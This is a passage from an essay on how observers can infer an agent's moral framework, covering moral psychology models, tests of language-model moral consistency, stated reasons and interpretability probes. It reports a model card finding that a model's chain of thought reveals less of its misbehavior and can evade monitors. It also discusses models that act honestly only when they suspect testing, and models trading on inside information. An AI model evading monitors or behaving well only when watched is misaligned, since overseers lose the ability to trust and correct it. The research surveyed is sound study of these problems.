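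The model assumes that with probability U a person answers according to the outcome. If not, then with probability D the person rejects the harm whatever the outcome. Otherwise the person accepts it. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D
P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

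U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)
D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose Ann rejects harm in 80 percent of congruent dilemmas and 40 percent of incongruent ones. Her U is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and her D is 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67. Bob rejects harm in only 45 percent of congruent dilemmas and, like Ann, in 40 percent of incongruent ones. His U is 0.05 and his D is about 0.42. A psychologist who used only incongruent dilemmas would give Ann and Bob the same score, although Ann is much more attentive to outcomes and also more averse to causing harm.

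Experiments have changed U and D separately. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task lowered participants' U but not their D, while a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised D but not U. *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) found that women's D was 0.57 standard deviations higher than men's, while men's U was only 0.10 standard deviations higher than women's. So if men accept sacrifices more readily than women, it is probably mainly because the harm troubles them less.

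#### The CNI model

Process dissociation cannot distinguish a perfect deontologist from a person who prefers doing nothing in every situation, because the harmful option in its dilemmas always involves doing something. Both will reject all the harmful acts, which gives a U of 0 and a D of 1.

The CNI model adds cases in which a moral norm calls for action. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) explains that the model's three quantities measure sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). In one dilemma, the participant is a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs that others need. In the reversed version, another surgeon is about to do this and the participant could intervene. Each version has one form where acting does more good than harm and another where it does more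 harm than good. The last column of the table shows how often 201 participants in one study approved of acting.

| Act | Consequences favour | Predicted rate of approval | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the patient | Acting | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 26% |
| Kill the patient | Not acting | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 20% |
| Stop the other surgeon | Acting | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 78% |
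| Stop the other surgeon | Not acting | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 67% |

Values of about 0.08 for C, 0.54 for N and 0.55 for I fit these figures to within about a percentage point. In this dilemma, the consequences hardly mattered to participants, but whether they would be killing the patient or protecting him mattered a great deal. Setting I to zero in the first two rows gives the process dissociation equations again, with C in place of U and N in place of D.

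The extra cases help explain the puzzle about psychopathy. In one study, participants with high psychopathy scores had a C of 0.13, an N of 0.00 and an I of 0.53, compared with 0.27, 0.36 and 0.59 for those with low scores. With these values, the first row of the table predicts that high scorers will accept 54 percent of standard sacrifices and low scorers 46 percent. The high scorers give more "utilitarian" answers even though consequences affect their judgements only about half as much.

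The extra cases also changed the interpretation of an earlier result. With process dissociation, the distracting task had seemed to weaken people's concern for outcomes. With the CNI model, Gawronski and colleagues found no reliable effect on C or N, but the task raised I from 0.47 to 0.52 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.55 in another. Distracted people apparently only became more reluctant to act. A design with two kinds of case couldn't reveal this, and one with more than four might change the interpretation again.

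No new case can test the model's assumption that consequences take precedence over norms, because the model fits every set of data equally well whichever order its three quantities come in. Gawronski and colleagues accept that this order is arbitrary. The choice rarely affects the conclusions, since reversing consequences and norms left the statistical significance of 21 out of 24 comparisons between groups unchanged.

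#### Do participants see the cases as intended?

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, doubt that the model separates what it is meant to separate. They argue that a bias against action is itself deontological, since "first, do no harm" is a rule about what one does, and utilitarians give no weight to the difference between acting and not acting in itself. They also think that reversing a case changes more than who acts. The norm against killing a patient is much stronger than the norm requiring a surgeon to stop a colleague from doing so. Stopping a colleague may also provoke retaliation or undermine lines of authority, and the colleague may know something that the participant doesn't.

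Baron and Goodwin's strongest evidence is that participants often gave answers that neither norms nor consequences seemed to support. Participants approved of an action in 29 percent of answers when both were supposed to count against it, and rejected it in 32 percent when both were supposed to count in its favour. Baron and Goodwin suspect that many participants disagreed with the researchers about which norms applied. In one dilemma, for example, the researchers assumed a norm in favour of paying a ransom to save a journalist, but many people believe that one should never pay kidnappers.

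Gawronski and colleagues concede that a preference for inaction can count as deontological, though they think it is worth measuring separately from sensitivity to norms. When they rechecked the ransom dilemma, the supposed norm had no effect on answers in six of eight studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. They recommend dropping the dilemma and report that doing so changed only one of 24 comparisons. As for whether participants had the right norms in mind, they reply that the model only describes patterns of answers, so participants need only respond as if they accepted the norms.

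This is a reasonable defence of the model as a description, but it limits what the model can show about anyone's framework. The researchers themselves say that a high N might come from conscious thoughts about norms, an emotional reaction to causing harm or something else. In a further reply, also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) add that a trait such as psychopathy may affect how people interpret ambiguous dilemmas rather than how much they care about norms or consequences. Likewise, an outcome-based adviser who expects the colleague to go ahead regardless would refuse to lie to him, just as an act-based adviser would.

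### Varying the cases for language models

Researchers can give a language model thousands of versions of a case, far more than any person would answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* uses this approach to test nine models on three scenarios. In the first, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak and must decide whether to intervene without approval. In the second, a support agent decides whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent at a financial company decides whether to answer a question about data policy directly or only provide a link. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran 10,500 trials per model.

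They don't say which choice is right. Instead, they look for four properties that they think any coherent policy should have:

- *Stability*: rewording a case without changing its morally relevant features shouldn't change the verdict.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise, the verdict may stay the same or move in one direction, but it shouldn't go back and forth.
- *Decisiveness*: the model shouldn't choose as if by tossing a coin. With p as the rate of choosing one option, the score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels, so a rate of 50 percent scores 0 and a rate of 90 percent scores 0.64.
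- *Pareto viability*: if everyone involved prefers one option and the relevant authorities permit it, the model should choose it.

No model had all four properties in all three scenarios. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed the rate of choosing an option by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Doing well in one scenario also did not reliably predict doing well in the others. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

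Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer a direct answer about data policy, which could show respect for the customer's wishes or a commitment to disclosure itself. Some versions of the scenario help separate these explanations. In them, the customer says they would rather read the policy online, and the legal team warns that the internal documents contain errors. The model still insisted on disclosure in the transcripts, which suggests that the customer's wishes did not explain its behavior.

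Other tests have found similar instability. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) prompted three small models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists, and asked them three variants of a question about each scenario. The researchers then translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions. The rate of contradiction ranged from negligible to 78 percent, depending on the framework and the scenario. The highest figure may exaggerate the problem, because the variants sometimes emphasized slightly different moral tensions, and a consistent deontologist could answer those differently. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rank 140 moral statements, and found that the phrasing of the instructions notably changed the rankings.

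A model's verdict can also depend on the language of the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On one set of dilemmas, it compared the models' verdicts with those of people who had judged the dilemmas in the same language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The low Hindi score doesn't necessarily mean that the models apply different values in Hindi, because they may just understand it less well. Their stated reasoning varied much less across languages than their verdicts did, though how much stated reasoning reveals is a separate question.

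### What unstable verdicts show

A model whose verdict depends on the wording may have no single moral framework. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* offers two explanations for this dependence and notes that its data fit both. The model may have an underlying policy that its sensitivity to wording obscures, as a person's slips can obscure theirs. Or the sensitivity may be part of the policy itself, with no other policy underneath.

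The largest shifts are hard to explain as random slips. For a rate to change by 99 points, the model must choose an option at least 99 percent of the time in one wording and at most 1 percent of the time in another, so it is almost perfectly consistent within each wording. Two observers who each saw only one of the wordings would conclude that the model held firm but opposite principles.

Such a model has something like the strange rules that an observer could safely ignore in a person. An observer who had seen twenty of the 32 kinds of consultation was left with 4,096 possible patterns. If each kind can come in five wordings that might matter, there are 160 kinds, and the same twenty observations leave 2¹⁴⁰ patterns. An observer can dismiss most of these for a human adviser, because people seldom change their minds about lying when someone rephrases the question, but this isn't true of some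 language models.

Still, the verdicts are fairly orderly. Once the researchers averaged over the five wordings, monotonicity was 0.9 or higher in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Most models, for example, recommended the upgrade less often as it became more expensive. In a separate test, seven models were invited to trade on inside information. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused almost every time, regardless of the setting that controls how random a model's output is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5 percent of trials at one setting and 53 percent at another.

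So a model may have a stable framework in some situations but not in others. It can have a firm policy on insider trading, for example, and none on data policies. The paper concludes that alignment cannot currently apply in any meaningful way to agents built on language models, but three scripted scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Still, anyone testing a model with a discriminating case should write it in several wordings. If the model lies in 60 percent of trials when a lie would prevent five others and in 50 percent when it would prevent nothing, an observer can infer little from the difference when rewording either case can move the rate by 40 points.

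### Where new cases run out

No new case can separate the act-based framework from an exact consequentialist copy of it. When a case could separate two frameworks, the observer may only be able to describe it, and people's answers about an imagined case can differ from what they would do in a real one. Their answers also vary with the question asked. In two studies, Gawronski and colleagues asked some participants whether an action was acceptable and others whether they would perform it. Participants' general preference for inaction was 0.48 and 0.44 when they were asked about acceptability, and 0.61 and 0.58 when they were asked whether they would act. Many people seem to accept actions that they wouldn't take themselves, and neither question shows what they would do in a real case.

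Nobody can ethically stage a real trolley case, and an observer might wait years for a real colleague who is about to deceive five clients. An undiscoverable lie is also hard to study, because the observer has to discover it. The economists' die-rolling experiments avoid this problem by measuring dishonesty only in groups, so they can't show whether a particular adviser is honest. The only other way to test an adviser's honesty is to deceive the adviser into believing that nobody is watching.

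Even a slight suspicion of being tested can spoil this test. Suppose an approval-based adviser stands to gain $1,000 from the lie and would consider getting caught as bad as losing $50,000. The adviser will tell the truth if they see more than about a 2 percent chance that the consultation is a test. A lie would still be strong evidence against the act-based and outcome-based frameworks, but honesty is weak evidence against the approval-based one unless the adviser was almost certain that nobody would find out. The same applies to a language model that can tell a scripted scenario from an ordinary request. A model that acts for approval has a reason to answer honestly in the scenario, so the observer will see the same answer that a model with a real objection to lying would give.

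## What stated reasons add

Two advisers refuse to lie to a colleague, even to stop the colleague from misleading five clients. One thinks that lying to people fails to respect them. The other is a consequentialist who ranks the outcome "that I lie now" as worse than any number of false beliefs. The two would act the same way in every case, but an observer who asks why they refused may get two different answers. When frameworks agree on every verdict, stated reasons are the natural evidence to look for, because they concern why someone acted, which the act itself leaves open.

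Stated reasons can also save time when frameworks do differ on some unobserved case. If the adviser explains one of the original twenty truthful answers by saying "I didn't want her to believe something false", that explanation immediately points to the outcome-based framework. Without it, the observer would need at least two new cases.

But giving a reason is also an act, and an adviser's framework affects which reason they give. An approval-based adviser will give whatever reason the listener is likely to admire. An outcome-based adviser will usually be candid, but might claim to think that lying is always wrong if this helps clients believe true advice. Suppose that 90 percent of act-based advisers, 80 percent of approval-based advisers and 20 percent of outcome-based advisers would say "lying is wrong". Hearing this then favours the act-based framework over the outcome-based one by 4.5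 to 1, but over the approval-based one by only 9 to 8, so an employer who mainly wants to exclude the approval-based adviser learns almost nothing from it.

These figures also assume that advisers know their own reasons, which psychologists have given some grounds to doubt.

### Reasons found after the judgement

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually make moral judgements by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence comes from an unpublished study that he and two colleagues ran with University of Virginia undergraduates. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes how the students judged three stories and responded to two requests. In one story, a man could save a loved one's life only by stealing, and the researchers expected students to weigh the arguments on each side. The other two stories were about incest and cannibalism. The requests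 were to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it, and to sign away one's soul after death. The researchers predicted that students would condemn the incest and cannibalism and reject the requests, but be unable to explain why.

In the incest story, which *Stranger than Fiction* reproduces, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, the experimenter then disputed each harm participants mentioned. If they said a child might be deformed, for example, the experimenter pointed to the contraception. Eventually the participants ran out of reasons. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*, and inferred that reasoning may never have caused the condemnation.

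In the interview, the experimenter tests a participant's stated reason by taking away the feature the participant cited and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the verdict apparently never depended on that feature. *Stranger than Fiction* treats such explanations as confabulation, meaning ill-grounded and inaccurate claims about why people judged as they did. An adviser could confabulate in the same way by sincerely explaining a refusal to lie with "my clients would suffer" but still refusing when no client would.

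However, participants may not have accepted that the feature was gone. They may not have believed the experimenter's stipulation that no harm resulted, or may have thought that Julie and Mark took a reckless risk and were lucky. People condemn drunk drivers who get home safely for taking that kind of risk. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* notes doubts about whether people see the incest as harmless. If they don't, their first reason may have been the real one, even though they failed to defend it.

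The interview may also miss some reasons. A participant might think that siblings shouldn't have sex, whatever the consequences, and have nothing to add. An experimenter looking for harms will call this person dumbfounded, even though they have stated an act-based framework quite accurately. Every framework includes some judgements that its holders can't give further reasons for. An act-based adviser would have the same trouble explaining what is wrong with a harmless lie, and an outcome-based adviser might struggle to explain what is bad about a false belief.

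*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* gives another explanation, that people learn taboo acts are wrong without ever discussing why. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, recount that in 2016 a Scottish petitions committee took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults, without addressing its arguments. On this view, people should have much more to say about lying, because they discuss it all the time. But their reasons wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because someone who has heard many arguments against lying can repeat them whether or not any of them influenced their judgment.

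Haidt's study gives some reason to think that sincere explanations can be wrong, but it is poor evidence of how often they are wrong, especially outside taboo subjects.

### The facsimile problem

Language models have been trained on far more moral argument than any person has heard. This creates the facsimile problem, which Haas and colleagues discussed in *Nature* in February 2026. A model that gives a good verdict with good reasons may only be imitating answers in its training data. Scientific American reported on a study in which 900 evaluators rated moral advice from GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the newspaper column The Ethicist. These ratings don't rule out imitation, because a good imitation of moral reasoning would presumably have received the same ones.

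UAB Reporter (2026) describes the tests that Haas and colleagues propose, drawing on an interview with their co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. Some are adversarial tests, designed to make an imitator fail. They use questions that the model can't have seen before and can't answer by guessing what people want to hear. One example involves a family and artificial insemination. *Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, presents two versions of a similar case. A man is infertile, and his father agrees to help the man's wife conceive. In one version, the father insists on sleeping with her and tells her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Either way, the child will be the husband's genetic half-sibling. A model that relied on a superficial resemblance to incest might condemn both versions,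 while one that responded to deception and consent should distinguish them.

Tests can also confirm competence by checking that a verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want evaluators to vary many such details in each question, some relevant and some not, and to repeat the questions in different formats. They cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

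A model that passed enough of these tests would be hard to dismiss as an imitator, because it would have to imitate the way good verdicts depend on relevant features, in cases nobody had written about. For someone who only wants to predict the model's verdicts, such imitation would be as good as competence. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might. Moore and Gottlieb's slides include a student's question about whether people could prove their own competence by the standard set for language models. If Haidt is even partly right, people would sometimes fail to meet that standard.

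### Noticing what matters

A test question often supplies the reasons along with the case. If a question mentions "a confused elderly customer" and "an expensive upgrade she doesn't need", a model that cites her confusion has shown only that it can pick out what the question states. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) used stories without this help. They asked six language models and some human volunteers to list the morally relevant features of each story, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each matters, reach an overall judgement and identify any further information they would need. Other people then compared the answers in pairs, without being told to look for any particular verdict.

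In the first experiment, 590 assessors compared answers about 12 stories from published collections. No model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, with a score of 0.33 relative to the human answers. Under Kilov and colleagues' statistical model, an assessor would prefer GPT-4o's list to the human one about 58 percent of the time.

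In the second experiment, 586 assessors compared answers about 12 unpublished stories. Kilov and colleagues had removed morally loaded language from the stories, so the relevant details were mixed with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than non-philosophers at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, meaning assessors would prefer its list 41 percent of the time instead of 53 percent. GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3 and a group of professional philosophers did about as well as the non-philosophers.

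Even the three weaker models did about as well as people at explaining why the features they had listed mattered. So an agent can give good reasons without having noticed the most important facts. An observer could test the adviser with a long email in which one line reveals that the client wrongly thinks her investment is insured. Bringing this up unprompted would be better evidence that the adviser cares about false beliefs than expressing the same concern when asked about honesty. But silence shows nothing about the adviser's values if the adviser never noticed the line.

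The experiments don't show why the models did worse. The second set of stories was new to the models and also lacked moral signposts, and either difference could explain the result. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in writing style may have influenced the assessors. They chose the best of several human answers to each story, so the models were compared with people at their most careful. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result is more useful for designing tests than for judging what current models can do.

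### Judging the reasons

Kilov and colleagues compare moral tests that score only verdicts to a mathematics test that rewards a system for predicting what people will answer. A system would do best on such a test by learning to repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Snoswell and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one assessed verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, often from crowd-workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is usually no agreed answer to match. Combining many people's judgements doesn't solve this, because different ways of combining them give different results, some of them inconsistent.

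They would prefer to test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, justifies its verdicts adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. Of the 69 papers, 33 asked models for justifications and 27 assessed their quality, but none investigated whether the justifications were the real basis for the verdicts. An observer who wants to know the adviser's framework needs this information, because an excellent justification may have had nothing to do with the verdict.

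More recent evidence suggests that models are good at finding reasons. MoReBench, a test by Chiu and colleagues, contains moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should make or avoid. Models' analyses satisfied only about 60 to 75 percent of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models had written essays. When they asked models to write lists too, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, the models also listed 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed, and missed 2,542 that the philosophers had listed.

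This is good evidence that models can identify relevant considerations. But four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 percent of the philosophers' points, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listing considerations therefore seems fairly easy, and it doesn't show which ones affect a model's verdicts. This ability may even make the observer's task harder, because an agent that can think of twenty relevant considerations can find a respectable reason for almost any verdict.

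The reasons a model gives can also depend on whether it gives them before or after its verdict. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by a research group on AI and normative theory, describes a study by Samway and colleagues of more than 50 models and 640 trolley problems. The models' reasoning before their verdicts was more deontological, while their explanations afterwards were more consequentialist. An observer who saw only one kind of text would be misled about the models' reasons.

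The same overview reports that the values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract accounted for only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. These models are old, but the human figure shows that people's stated values also leave most of the variation in their judgements unexplained.

### When a reason constrains

Snoswell and colleagues argue that justifications are valuable only to the extent that they express considerations the agent would treat as equally binding in similar cases. This suggests two checks. First, a reason should help predict verdicts in cases the observer chooses after hearing it, since almost any reason can fit known cases. Second, changing the feature the reason cites should change the verdict, while changing other features should not.

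Suppose three advisers, Carla, David and Elena, have been honest in every consultation so far, and each explains, "I told her the truth because I didn't want her to believe something false." The observer then arranges 80 new cases for each adviser in which a lie would earn a commission. In half of the cases the client would believe the lie, and in the other half she would not, because she has read an independent report. The firm could find out about the lie in half of each group. The table shows how many times each adviser refuses to lie.

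| Effect of the lie | Carla | David | Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives the client, firm could find out | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Deceives the client, firm could never find out | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Deceives nobody, firm could find out | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Deceives nobody, firm could never find out | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Carla refuses in 37 of the 40 cases where the client would be deceived and in 9 of the 40 where the client wouldn't be. She refuses 23 times when the firm could find out and 23 times when it couldn't. Deception makes no difference to how often David refuses, but he refuses 37 times when the firm could find out and 11 times when it couldn't, so he looks like an approval-based adviser who gives an outcome-based explanation. Elena almost always refuses.

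Without the stated reason, an observer who had seen only honest consultations would probably predict that Carla would refuse every time, and would be right in 46 of the 80 cases. An observer who believed her stated reason would predict a refusal only when the client would be deceived, and would be right in 68. Relying on the stated reason reduces the number of correct predictions from 48 to 40 for David and from 78 to 40 for Elena.

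Elena's reason may still be true. She might object both to lying and to false beliefs, and either objection alone would make her refuse to tell a lie that would deceive someone. The observer could test this with the case of the client whom someone else has already misled. If Elena corrects the mistake, false beliefs probably matter to her as well. An observer who concluded from the table alone that Elena had confabulated would be making an error like the one Haidt's critics suspect.

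Carla's result has another possible interpretation, because stating a reason can change what someone does next. She may never have thought about why she told the truth, so she gave the first answer that came to mind and then felt bound by it. Her statement would then be a poor guide to her reasons in the original consultations but a good guide to her future conduct, which is what matters to her next client. With a language model, an observer can partly distinguish the two interpretations by asking for the reason in one conversation and presenting the new cases in others, where the model can't refer back to what it wrote.

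Like any test that relies on new cases, this one fails for exact copies, which is where stated reasons seemed most useful. The observer could instead argue with the adviser. If Carla's exact copy became convinced that outcomes can't be ranked relative to an agent, the copy should have doubts about refusing to lie, whereas an act-based adviser would have no reason to. But people in Haidt's interviews kept their verdicts even after every argument they gave was refuted, so an adviser who kept the same verdict might have either framework.

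### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Since they usually can't observe that process directly, some test whether the explanation helps predict the model's other answers, as the observer did with Carla.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this approach. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model then predicts how the first will answer a related question with some details changed. In one example, the questions are about heart disease. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested. The researchers also conclude that the explanations revealed something about the models that an outside observer couldn't otherwise have learned. An explanation can improve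 predictions without being complete, though. Carla's reason was very helpful but still gave the wrong prediction in 12 of 80 cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase comparison in which both people and language models make the predictions, which matters because an explanation could help one and not the other.

For safety, developers often care less about a complete explanation than about whether the chain of thought would reveal misconduct. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a setback. Its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes "a substantial decrease" in the *monitorability* of the model's chain of thought compared with previous models. According to a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information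 about its misbehavior. OpenAI tested the model both in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions, and that OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. These qualifications matter, but a model that misbehaves less often doesn't necessarily explain its good behavior any better.

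An innocent chain of thought is weaker evidence when monitorability is lower. Suppose an approval-based model writes something like "the client might check" 80 percent of the time when it tells a client the truth, and a model that cares about clients never writes this. A chain of thought without such a remark then favours the caring model by 5 to 1. If the approval-based model writes the remark only 40 percent of the time, the same chain of thought favours the caring model by less than 2 to 1.

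Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can process information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next piece of text. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about the effect on Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

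## What internal evidence and training history add

If a language model's written reasoning is missing or unfaithful, researchers can still examine the computation behind its answers. Suppose two ordinary computer programs advise clients, and both have told the truth in every consultation so far. One program discards any statement that would be a lie. The other predicts what the client will believe after each possible statement and chooses the statement that leaves the fewest false beliefs. An observer who could read the code would soon see that the first program was act-based and the second outcome-based, without waiting for a case in which they behaved differently.

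A language model is harder to read than a program with hand-written rules, because it consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training. But researchers can record everything that happens inside it, change any part and run the same question again, which nobody can do with a human adviser.

### Probing for ethical frameworks

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text has some property. Researchers choose the weights that work best on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

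In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained separate probes for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, justice and commonsense morality on six models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took their examples from a benchmark with a different kind of question for each framework. In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe correctly answered about 95 percent of new virtue questions, and the utilitarian probe about 84 percent of utilitarian ones.

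Xu and colleagues also tested each probe on the other frameworks' questions. The deontology probe answered about 67 percent of virtue questions correctly, while the commonsense probe answered about 51 percent of justice questions correctly, hardly better than guessing. If the models represented only whether something was good or bad, a probe trained on one framework should work about equally well on all of them. The researchers conclude that the models represent the frameworks separately, though with a lot of overlap.

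However, the questions differ in more than moral theory. The virtue questions ask whether a behavior reflects a certain trait, which requires no view about right and wrong. The utilitarian questions present two scenarios, A and B, and the right answer is the letter of the more pleasant one. A probe trained on one task could fail at the other simply because the tasks are different.

When the deontological and utilitarian probes confidently disagreed about a scenario, the model's answers also varied more from one attempt to the next. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.36 in the three models tested, so disagreement between the probes accounted for roughly 8 to 13 percent of the variation in consistency. Hard questions might cause both the disagreement and the inconsistency, and the researchers did not control for difficulty.

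After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran three more checks. Rewording the scenarios without changing their meaning often changed the probes' predictions, so the probes had partly learned the benchmark's phrasing. Pushing the models' activations in the directions that the probes had identified changed whether a model preferred answer A or answer B, but didn't make its ethical judgements more accurate. A preliminary third check suggested that complex or ambiguous scenarios may cause both the disagreement between probes and the inconsistent answers. Xu and colleagues still regard the differences between frameworks as a sound description of the models' internal structure. I doubt that this description tells us much about ethics if it depends on how one benchmark words its questions.

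### Tracing moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) had more success with the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt helped develop. The theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus about 200 in which someone broke only a social convention, and averaged a model's activations over each group. Subtracting the convention average from the care average, for example, gives a direction that represents care in that model.

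Yu and colleagues tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models that had not yet been trained as assistants, posts about each foundation tended to lie modestly further along the matching direction than non-moral posts. In the best of these models, a post about a given foundation outscored a non-moral one about 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. For loyalty, the typical figure across models was 56 percent. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers measured each one at the layer where the two groups were furthest apart.

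The foundations also overlapped in ways the theory doesn't predict. The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. In 12 of the 14 models studied, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity was far from everything else. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14. This last finding is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which describes the foundations as irreducible dimensions.

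### Encoded but not used

Even if a probe could use an adviser's internal activity to predict what a utilitarian would say about every case, the adviser might not be a utilitarian. A Kantian who has taught Bentham for years knows what Bentham would say about most things, and a good enough brain scanner could presumably detect that knowledge. A successful probe shows that an agent has the information, but the agent may not use it to make decisions.

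This is a particular concern for language models. Yu and colleagues found that the moral directions were already there after the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text, and that later training strengthened or weakened them but did not create them. A model that predicts what people will write has to represent what they care about. For example, it needs to represent respect for authority to continue an authoritarian's speech, whether or not authority will affect the advice it later gives.

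The researchers also choose which categories to look for, just as an observer chooses which properties may count as reasons, so the method won't find a framework that isn't among them. Averaging any two groups of examples and subtracting one average from the other always produces a direction. The method produced separate directions for loyalty and authority even though the models barely distinguished the two, and it would produce one for a category that no moral theory recognises.

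The examples can reproduce the original problem too. Suppose a researcher looks for the adviser's representation of lying by comparing lies with true statements. If every lie in the sample deceives the client and risks disapproval, the resulting direction will combine all three features. Even if that direction affects the adviser's choices, the researcher can't tell whether the adviser minds lying, false beliefs or disapproval, just as in the twenty consultations. To separate them, the researcher needs examples of lies that nobody believes, true statements that mislead and lies that nobody could trace.

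### What interventions add

In an *intervention*, researchers change some of a model's activations and check whether its answer changes. Yu and colleagues added multiples of each moral direction to a model's activations while it answered a standard questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's endorsement of that foundation rose or fell almost in proportion to the amount added. The researchers also used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into many narrower features. In one model, the care foundation included separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. In four models, adjusting the ten features most aligned with a foundation usually had a larger effect than adjusting the whole direction.

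These results are much better evidence than a probe's accuracy because they show that the directions can affect what a model says, though not that they normally do. A change in a model's questionnaire answers also may not change its decisions, since a model that agrees more strongly that compassion matters might still give the same client the same advice.

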